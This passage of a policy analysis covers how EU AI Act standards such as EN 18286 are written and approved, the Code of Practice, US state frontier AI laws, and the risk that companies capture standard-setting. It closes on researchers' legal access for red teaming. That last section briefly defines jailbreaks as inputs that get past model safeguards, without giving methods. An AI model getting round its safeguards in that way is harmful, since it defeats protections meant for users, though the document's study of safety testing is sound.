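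4. National bodies normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. The catalogue's later entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, shows that the vote closed on June 11, 2026.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. They adopted EN 18286 on July 12, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Their national members must then adopt it as a national standard.
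6. The Commission checks the text against the law and the original request.
7. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 in October, and the presumption of compliance took effect on October 14, 2026.
8. A member state or the European Parliament can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

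CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published on July 30, at step 5, said that the standard "changes everything" and called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The standard gave companies no legal advantage at that point. Following it in August produced good documentation, but only after October 14 could a company that followed it require a regulator to presume that it complied.

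A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, and a regulator may still produce evidence that a company following the standard has broken the law. The presumption of compliance applies only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", in the words of the European Commission's 2025 request. EN 18286 covers Article 17, on quality management, so following it creates no presumption that a hiring system is accurate or secure.

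The Commission's check at step 6 appears to be serious. Its officials use a checklist to assess, for instance, whether the text is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts then in progress and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure.

The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still overlook a danger to the people its system judges. The international standard was ready in 2023, and rejecting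 it meant waiting three more years for a European one.

The Commission has less power over the drafting. It told the Ombudsman that standardization was a private activity and it could not interfere with technical content that met the legal requirements. If it rejects a standard, it can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the AI Act, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. A rejection would leave companies without a standard for some time, which gives the Commission a reason to accept a merely adequate text.

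### Access to the drafts

Outsiders have no right to see what JTC 21 is writing until the public enquiry. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Participants also promise not to reveal the identities or employers of other participants when they use information that is not in the official minutes.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for one working group's minutes and the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman, relying on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that the Commission had to disclose such standards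 on request because of the public interest in free access to the law.

The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that until then the ruling does not apply to drafts or minutes, and that the Commission must withhold them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it gives the public a right to read the text only after the chance to change it has passed. The public enquiry only partly makes up for this, because a reader who first sees a draft at that stage cannot tell which options the committee rejected or why.

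On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, which it does not have to follow. CEN and CENELEC are private organizations outside her authority.

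### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission set an April 2025 deadline for the standards for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC missed it and then a second deadline in August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes them. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then return them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft did well at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. The first version to gain legal force would then be one that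 public comments had not changed. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a vote anyway.

The measures did not produce a full set of standards in time. Three other important drafts reached public enquiry only in May 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282* show that the drafts on logging and cybersecurity reached that stage about fifteen and eight months late, respectively.

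| Subject | Document | Status in late 2026 | Publication date projected by iTeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force since October 14, 2026 | – |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 | – |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on May 28, 2026 | May 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry on May 7, 2026 | January 2027 |

The projected dates are approximate. While EN 18286 was at the enquiry stage, iTeh projected its publication for the end of January 2027, but it came out six months early. Each standard must also pass the Commission's review after publication, and that review took about three months for EN 18286.

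The EU responded to the delays by postponing parts of the law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated July 8, 2026. The regulation moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the preamble, late standards and slow preparations by national governments made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

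The Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. Under that proposal, a committee that included companies subject to the rules could have delayed them by working slowly. The final law removes that option by setting fixed dates, although the legislature has now shown that it will move a date when the standards are late.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She is right that postponement leaves most of the duties unchanged. But if missing standards were a large part of the burden, as the preamble suggests, the extra time will help companies that can use standards published in 2027.

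In October 2026 the Commission proposed broader changes to its standards system. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time it takes to write a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies, under certain conditions. If it becomes law, an industry consortium's document might gain legal effect in Europe without starting in a committee like JTC 21.

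### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead.

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for such codes. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to chair four working groups. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments sent comments and attended meetings, but the chairs wrote the text and nobody voted on it. The Commission published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on July 10, 2025. Three weeks later, the Commission and a board of member states confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to comply with the act. The process took less than a year, far less than JTC 21 needed for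 its first standard.

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, while one that refuses must show this by other means. Only a harmonised standard can provide a presumption of compliance, so signing the Code does not create one.

In practice the difference may be small, because the Commission both endorsed the Code and enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also publishes guidance on how to read the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a company to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking its most serious risks. It uses the methods lawyers apply to statutes, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text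 and related law, and the purpose of the rule, and ends with a detailed checklist. No company has to sign the Code, but one that does can now expect officials to read it much as they would read a law.

The Commission could go further and adopt the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it "general validity" across the EU. A complainant told the European Ombudsman about possible discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines, and suggested this step. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission for its reasoning on the suggestion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

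### The American route

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable and expensive AI models. The laws rely mainly on documents in which companies describe their own safety practices, and none sets up a procedure like the EU's for approving a particular standard.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework". Most of the law's reporting duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the official digest reproduced by Plural Policy. The law therefore lists best practices, which a consortium could write, alongside formal standards, and a company that adopts few of either can meet this requirement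 by describing that approach. But the company must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which required companies to have reasonable safeguards and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A court would probably have decided what was reasonable by looking at what other developers did, so industry practice could have mattered even without an explicit reference to it. New York then amended the act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended version with laws that generally require developers to "assess and disclose" how they manage risks, and Davis Wright Tremaine's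 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized".

Illinois added outside audits with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain their "compliance with industry safety standards", as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) puts it. From January 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year to check whether it met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls work.

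According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have long had such standards, which cover matters like independence and evidence but not how to judge the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities. Auditors will need criteria for that by 2028, and AI companies and their consortia are well placed to supply them.

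Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer with a similar safety protocol as meeting one of the bill's requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Article 56 is the basis for the Code of Practice. At the federal level, an executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models. The order left the definition of those models to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

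### How a consortium's advice could reach an auditor or a court

Suppose the Frontier Model Forum published a paper advising developers to retest each model every six months after release to see whether it can help people make biological weapons. The Forum's member companies would have written the paper, and no law would require anyone to follow it.

A developer then has to describe in its California framework how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. Citing the Forum's paper is an easy way to do this, so the developer writes that it repeats the tests every six months. This turns the advice into a commitment the state can enforce. If the developer skips a test to save money, it risks a penalty for failing to follow its own framework.

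In 2028, an auditor working under the Illinois law could ask for a company's test records, find an eleven-month gap and report that the company did not follow its own framework. If another company had never committed to such testing, its auditor may still use the Forum's paper as a measure of good practice, but would have a weaker basis for criticism.

Finally, someone injured in an attack sues the developer for negligence, arguing that testing every six months would have revealed the danger. American courts accept an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, so the victim could cite the paper if the developer had ignored it, and the developer could cite it if it had complied. That defense might still fail. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few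 tug owners then supplied radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless and so cannot set its own legal standard.

The developer can weaken the commitment by changing its framework to require a test only once a year, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the Forum's members all prefer yearly tests, they can revise the paper too, and the auditor would then apply the weaker practice.

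### Legal effect in EME and in AI standards

EME drew its legal effect from section 1201 of the DMCA. The law protected a CDM that controlled access to a film whether or not W3C had approved the interface to it, so publishing the standard did not change a company's right to sue. W3C had not granted that right and could not revoke it, so EFF had to ask companies to give it up.

AI standards gain legal effect when a law refers to them or presumes that anyone who follows them complies. EN 18286 had no special status until the European Commission cited it, and the Commission could have refused. Anyone who wants a better standard can therefore urge the Commission to withhold citation until the drafters improve the text. American states have no official with that power. There, a consortium's practice gains force when a company adopts it in a framework, or when an auditor or judge accepts it as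 a benchmark.

### For and against industry drafting

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it considered industry's role in the drafting "central" because turning legal requirements into technical specifications "requires highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and because private companies were the main users of those specifications. CEN and CENELEC add that harmonised standards "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". The argument from expertise is strong for frontier AI because a few companies know most about how their models behave and how their tests fail. They are also more likely to follow a practice that their own engineers consider workable.

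Supporters of industry standards also often cite speed, but formal standards in Europe have been slow. Forty-one months passed between the Commission's first request and the first citation. A consortium can publish much faster because fewer people have to agree, but some of the delay in JTC 21 comes from the consultation that gives its standards more legitimacy.

Corporate Europe Observatory does not accept that the companies' expertise justifies their influence. It told the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to apply rules on transparency and balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups, and it saw "a clear overriding public interest" in knowing who the experts worked for. Meeting these demands would leave engineers from AI companies on the committees but let outsiders see who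 they were and what they had proposed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues that a federal law should let public agencies start formal standard-setting and "hold companies to those standards". It also criticizes SB 53 for lacking "updateability". The law's reference to industry best practices does update in one sense, because its meaning changes when those practices change. But this does not ensure that the practices become stricter as models become more capable.

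Even this group suggests that an agency could draw on best practices "emerging from industry commitments" when it writes standards, which could include minimum safety measures. Under its proposal, companies would still supply much of the technical content, but the agency would decide which practices became mandatory, and a company could not avoid a requirement by editing its own framework.

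## The risk that AI companies capture the standards

A company that helps write an AI safety standard has a reason to make it easy to meet. It can often do so while following every rule of procedure, which makes capture hard to tell from ordinary participation. The EME dispute suggests five steps by which a few companies could come to control a standard:

1. They settle the scope before critics arrive. The HTML group took up EME as an extension without first asking W3C's members, and in 2016 the chair ruled the covenant out of scope.
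2. They can credibly threaten to leave. W3C believed that browser makers would develop EME elsewhere if it refused.
3. Few critics can afford to take part. By Halpin's count, browser and DRM makers supplied 53% of the working group and civil society 4%.
4. The members deliberate in private. W3C never published how its members had answered the question of a covenant.
5. Someone the critics cannot outvote makes the final ruling. Berners-Lee overruled the objections to EME, a power that now belongs to the W3C Council.

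None of these five steps is improper in itself, and a standard could go through all of them and still be good, but each is a place to look for evidence of capture.

### Settling the scope

The European Commission, rather than companies, chose the subjects of the AI Act's standards. Its 2023 request listed ten, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. But JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, still has to define terms and decide how much detail to require. Companies had a head start on both, because many of the committee's drafts grew out of international standards that company employees had edited.

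Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) draws on public documents, social media and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. It reports that more than a third of the standards in development at JTC 21 closely resembled texts from ISO and IEC. Seven of the international texts listed an editor, and six of those editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral and many of its sources are anonymous, but JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, confirmed some of its account on the record.

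The best-documented case is the fight over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems. A Microsoft employee edited it and then edited JTC 21's work on the same subject. According to a participant in both committees, large US technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. The participant said the standard's definition of risk would have let a company weigh people's rights against profit. Hallensleben also thought the standard fitted the act badly, because it dealt with an organization's processes while the act dealt with products.

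JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what suited the act, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. The argument delayed work on quality management for more than a year. If this was an attempt at capture, it failed, largely because the AI Act contained its own definition of risk, which could be compared with the committee's. The same participant said that nobody in the international committee had challenged the committee's definition until it came up in Europe. A developer can still cite ISO/IEC 42001 in its California framework, because no official in California has to decide whether the definition is good enough.

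Companies can also shape a draft by being first to offer text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often began with an open call for contributions. A company could submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stayed to that policy, the less the company would have to change. A policy that engineers have already used may well be a better starting point than a blank page, but everyone else then has to notice what it leaves out.

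Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and asked how industry might capture the regulation of general-purpose AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, the most common answer. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. These figures reflect what a small group of experts believed about US policy as a whole, not how often companies succeeded.

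### Threatening to leave

Browser makers could ignore W3C, but a company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU must obey the AI Act even if it dislikes the standards. If it leaves JTC 21, it only loses its influence over their text.

The threat not to take part is more useful to companies when the document is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, saying it went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both announced this after the text was final, so their refusals are not evidence that they won any concession. But the chairs knew while drafting that a code without the main developers' signatures would achieve little, so a company could benefit from the threat without making it explicitly.

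Companies in formal standard-setting can instead try to move the work to a friendlier body. One participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push to do things at ISO", where European consumer and labor groups have no automatic right to attend. Some interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 for this purpose. They offered no proof, and honest disagreement about the meaning of risk could also have delayed the work by a year. Companies did benefit from the delay, because the EU postponed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, but this shows only that they had a motive.

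The Commission can also give the work to a different standards body. It left ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. W3C had no comparable power over the companies that wrote EME.

### The cost of taking part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others had described as members, and checked other online sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people, 55% of whom worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the members of three national committees that feed into JTC 21.

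| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Not given |

More than half of the corporate representatives at JTC 21 came from European companies. Nearly a quarter came from American companies, which more often sent several people. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees among the representatives, while most European firms had one.

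The JTC 21 count is a sample. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the group found at most about 70% of them, and it could not confirm every claim of membership. There is reason to expect bias in who reported their membership online, although the group saw none, because consultants can attract clients by advertising a seat on the committee and so gain more from it than civil servants do. The national figures also show an industry majority, and they do not depend on LinkedIn because those committees published their member lists.

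The European Commission has given two different accounts of whether industry is in the majority. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it as acknowledging that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The Commission called this a "functional feature" of technical standards and said that experts from civil society were more numerous than for other safety laws. By February 2026, it had told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Its evidence was a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness.

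The membership may have changed between the two counts, or the counts may have used different categories. A self-employed consultant, for example, might count as an independent in the questionnaire but as industry in the LinkedIn search. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many people had answered the questionnaire, and the results are on an internal platform closed to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether industry makes up more than half of the members.

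Attendance doesn't show who writes the standards either. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses attended, as did several nonprofits. But according to an officer of one national AI committee, only about twenty people there followed the work closely, and at most five wrote the text.

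A large company has an advantage in that small group because it can pay someone to do the work full time. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, said that collecting her members' views while attending meetings was a full-time job. The participant from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents. A multinational can also join the national body in every country where it has an office. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organization BEUC, saw a company's expert in one national delegation defend a comment by a colleague in another.

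Some companies have hosted or sponsored meetings as well as taking part in them. JTC 21 held a plenary meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Microsoft employees also regularly headed at least three national delegations. None of this shows that anyone changed a clause. Heads of delegation have to present the position that their national committee agreed on, so they can try to persuade colleagues but cannot vote as they choose.

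### Deliberating in private

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants at JTC 21's meetings hear each speaker's name and country but not the speaker's employer. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands and expressing much the same opinion, which looked like consensus until the expert realized that they all had "the same line manager". Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, and several sources thought that large companies hired them to gain a voice in countries where the companies had no office.

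Working groups decide by consensus, so if seven colleagues appear to represent seven countries, the group may believe that one company's opinion has wide support. The story is anonymous and might be unusual, but the people responsible for checking could not find out whether it was. The European Commission said that the only thing its officials could see about an expert's affiliation was which national body had appointed the expert.

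The Commission also argued that the public's right to read finished standards did not extend to minutes and drafts. The European Ombudsman was less certain, because the EU's Court of Justice had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She made this point in a letter of April 30, 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She also asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open, but in November she only made suggestions.

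In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. They mentioned a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 Hallensleben also published a table of the committee's projects, a step he called "highly unusual". From these sources, an outsider can learn which standards are late but not who proposed or opposed a particular clause.

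W3C was more open than this in one respect, because the EME working group's emails were public. Anyone can still read Cotton's refusal to discuss the covenant.

### Making the final ruling

National standards bodies vote on JTC 21's texts, and a national committee decides each country's position. In the three countries that Corporate Europe Observatory examined, most committee members came from industry, so companies influence the vote indirectly. The four organizations that EU law recognizes as representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses can comment and even chair groups, but they cannot vote.

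AI companies have no seat when the Commission decides whether to give the standard legal effect. This is the clearest difference from W3C, where the Director ruled on objections from members whose dues funded the organization. In written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) said it was following the AI standards "much more than usual".

The protection depends on who checks the drafts. By February 2026, seven Commission officials had registered to observe JTC 21, five of them from one unit of the AI Office. The Commission had relied on the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess drafts of some earlier standards. That firm had several representatives at JTC 21 and worked for companies in the industry. The Commission confirmed that it would not use the firm for AI standards and decided to have its own staff assess them.

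### Lobbying over the Code of Practice

The drafting of the Code was more open than JTC 21's work, but the Commission invited developers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, giving them access that others did not have. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* treats this as part of a longer campaign in which large technology firms fought "tooth and nail" against regulation of the most advanced models.

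In January 2025, the group had predicted that developers would do "the bulk of the work". This overstated the developers' role, because the independent chairs wrote the text. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, had argued that the Code would oblige developers to reduce risks they were "uniquely placed to address". To find out whether a test for dangerous capabilities is practical, a chair has to ask the people who run such tests. The chairs could have asked them in front of the other participants, though companies might then have said less about their unreleased models.

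One change between drafts shows why access is hard to assess. In the second draft, the chairs included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most capable models had to examine. In the third, they moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The change made compliance easier, and civil society groups objected to it. But the chairs may have had a legal reason. The AI Act reserves these duties for risks specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The drafts do not show whose comments led to the change.

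### Capture or expertise

Even critics of industry's role in standard-setting accept part of the argument for it. Giorgi said that laws would become more complex if legislators had to settle every technical detail. Corporate Europe Observatory cites Yates and Murphy's *Engineering Rules*, a history that credits committees of engineers with writing useful standards that governments "were rarely willing to set". According to the book, national committees came first, international bodies followed around the Second World War, and from the 1980s more of the work moved to industry consortia and bodies such as those that write internet standards.

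Web standards suggest that this arrangement works well when bad rules hurt the companies that write them. If browser makers agree on a bad way to display text, their own products suffer and their customers complain, so they have good reason to avoid it. EME was an exception because it mainly harmed security researchers, disabled viewers and makers of rival players, who had few seats in the group. AI safety standards are often more like EME. If a standard for hiring software allows too much bias, it harms rejected applicants, most of whom will never know about the bias.

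Expertise also covers only some of the questions. An engineer can explain how to measure whether a hiring system makes more mistakes about women than about men, but deciding how large a difference the law should tolerate is a question of fairness, which technical knowledge cannot settle. Before the AI Act became law, Christine Galvagna of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, concluded in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

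A committee can avoid the question by prescribing a procedure without requiring a result. Shrishak said that a company that follows every step in a standard for finding and reducing bias in its data "can tick all the boxes", and its system may still cause harm. Hallensleben agreed that standards focused on process made outcomes harder to enforce, and said that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements. A committee can produce such a standard without breaking any rules, and some participants will support it for honest reasons, because fixed thresholds can become outdated while test methods are still changing.

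A high share of industry members therefore proves little either way. It would be more useful to follow particular changes. Suppose a draft says that providers of hiring software "shall" compare error rates between groups of applicants, and the next draft says that they "should". Several kinds of evidence would help to explain the change:

- The submissions would show who asked for it, and whether the new wording came from one company or from several independent experts.
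- The reasons might include something others could check, such as data showing that most employers have too few applicants for a reliable comparison.
- The companies' own practice could support or undermine those reasons. A company that already runs the comparison can hardly call it impossible.
- The direction of other changes matters too. People with real expertise should sometimes propose stricter rules, because they know of failures that outsiders have missed. If nearly every company proposal makes the text weaker, expertise is a poor explanation.

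Comparing committees that have different members but work on the same subject would also help. The history of ISO/IEC 42001 allows roughly this comparison. Participants described the international committee as almost entirely controlled by large technology companies and JTC 21 as more diverse, and only JTC 21 questioned the definition of risk. The comparison is imperfect because JTC 21 also had to work with a law that defined risk differently.

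For most JTC 21 standards, outsiders cannot make these checks because the early drafts and the submissions are confidential. Critics therefore cannot prove capture, and companies cannot show that the changes they proposed were sound. The public record does show that companies have more people and more time than their critics, and that at least one attempt to introduce a definition that suited companies reached the European committee. It does not show that companies have weakened any standard now in force.

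### Remedies and their record

A government's power to reject a standard has the best record so far, since the Commission used it against ISO/IEC 42001, but a refusal causes delay. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards respect fundamental rights. It also proposes replacing the outside consultants with a permanent assessment body within the Commission, staffed from several disciplines. The review would then depend less on a handful of officials, but they would still see only what the committee delivered and not what it had rejected.

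The EU also pays for some of the critics to attend. According to the European Commission, average annual grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. The money covers all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. It has helped ANEC place experts in every JTC 21 working group and Small Business Standards lead the group that wrote EN 18286, though ECOS seems mostly to observe.

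The funded seats carry no vote, and the grants do not guarantee a place at ISO and IEC, where many of the drafts begin. The Commission's evaluation found that EU money covered most of these organizations' costs but that they still struggled to contribute to international standards. Giving them votes in JTC 21 would be a larger change, but EFF's defeat at W3C, where it had a vote, suggests that a vote is not enough either.

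Rules on conflicts of interest have not been tried in JTC 21, because the Commission refused to introduce them. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that the same requirement in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it does not apply to Corporate Europe Observatory's milder requests, such as making consultants name their clients. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need study, though it is hard to see why listing the authors' employers would reduce sales of standards.

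Publishing JTC 21's votes would be of limited help, because the votes belong to countries. The results would show that Ireland or France had supported a text, but not who had persuaded its national committee. Readers would also need the committees' membership lists, which only a few countries publish. The secrecy of W3C's ballot on EME withheld more information from the public, because each vote belonged to a single organization.

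Public drafts have worked well where drafters have tried them. The chairs of the Code of Practice published theirs and still finished quickly, and readers noticed the change on discrimination because they could compare the texts. If the Commission had also required the chairs to publish the comments behind each major change, with a short reason for accepting or rejecting them, readers could have judged the explanation for it too. Companies could have kept details of unreleased models out of the published comments.

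Some of these ideas may soon become law. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new regulation on standards includes a chief standardisation officer, a centre of excellence, and requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. The Brussels Times reports that the proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. If the Commission could produce these quickly, its threat to reject a weak text would be more believable.

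The proposal's main aim is speed, though, and ANEC has warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on December 3, three business associations welcomed the proposal's aims but asked for stronger representation of small firms. Both concerns are reasonable, because a shorter timetable favors participants who already have a draft and the staff to defend it.

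## Legal protection and access for outside AI researchers, 2023–2026

Outside researchers can make up for some of the weaknesses of a safety standard by testing AI models and publishing what they find. They need access to the models, and developers usually control that access.

Browser makers had less control over outside research than AI developers do. In 2017, a researcher could study a CDM by downloading a browser that contained one. A vendor could threaten to sue, but the researcher still had the program. The most capable AI models mostly run on their developers' computers, and researchers reach them through accounts. A developer can end a study by closing the researcher's account, without going to court.

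### What can stop a test

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies' terms of service banned many of the tests that had exposed flaws in AI models. For example, a company may forbid users to make its model write hate speech, but a researcher has to try to make it do so to find out whether the safeguards work. Researchers call this testing red teaming, and an input that gets past the safeguards a jailbreak.

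A company can enforce its terms by suing or by closing accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of public-interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They described one artist who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, costing the artist hundreds of dollars. Midjourney wrote in its terms that if users infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

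The artist co-wrote the paper, so this account is firsthand but not neutral. The paper shows that suspensions happened but doesn't establish how often. Its authors acknowledged that their informal discussions with colleagues missed people whom the risks had kept out of the field.

Their evidence about lawsuits came mostly from other kinds of research. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. Because a hosted model runs on the developer's computers, a researcher who breaks the terms of service might face such a claim, although it is unclear how the law applies to tricking a model. In 2024 OpenAI accused the New York Times, which was suing it for copyright infringement, of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence. Because the newspaper was its opponent in court, the accusation is weak evidence of how OpenAI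 would treat a safety researcher.

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and it may not cover someone who studies bias or bad medical advice.

An account does not always give researchers the access they need, either. *Testing the Black Box*, a June 2026 paper on health chatbots, explains that companies limit how many questions a user can ask and use software to block automated visitors. It also notes that an API is easier to test but may behave differently from the chatbot patients use, which can remember earlier conversations and have its own safety filters. A study done through the API could therefore miss harmful answers or report ones that patients would never see.

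The terms also tend to become stricter over time, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). Police forces and employers have begun trying AI for interviews, but the terms of some models prevent academics from testing them for these uses. The paper proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

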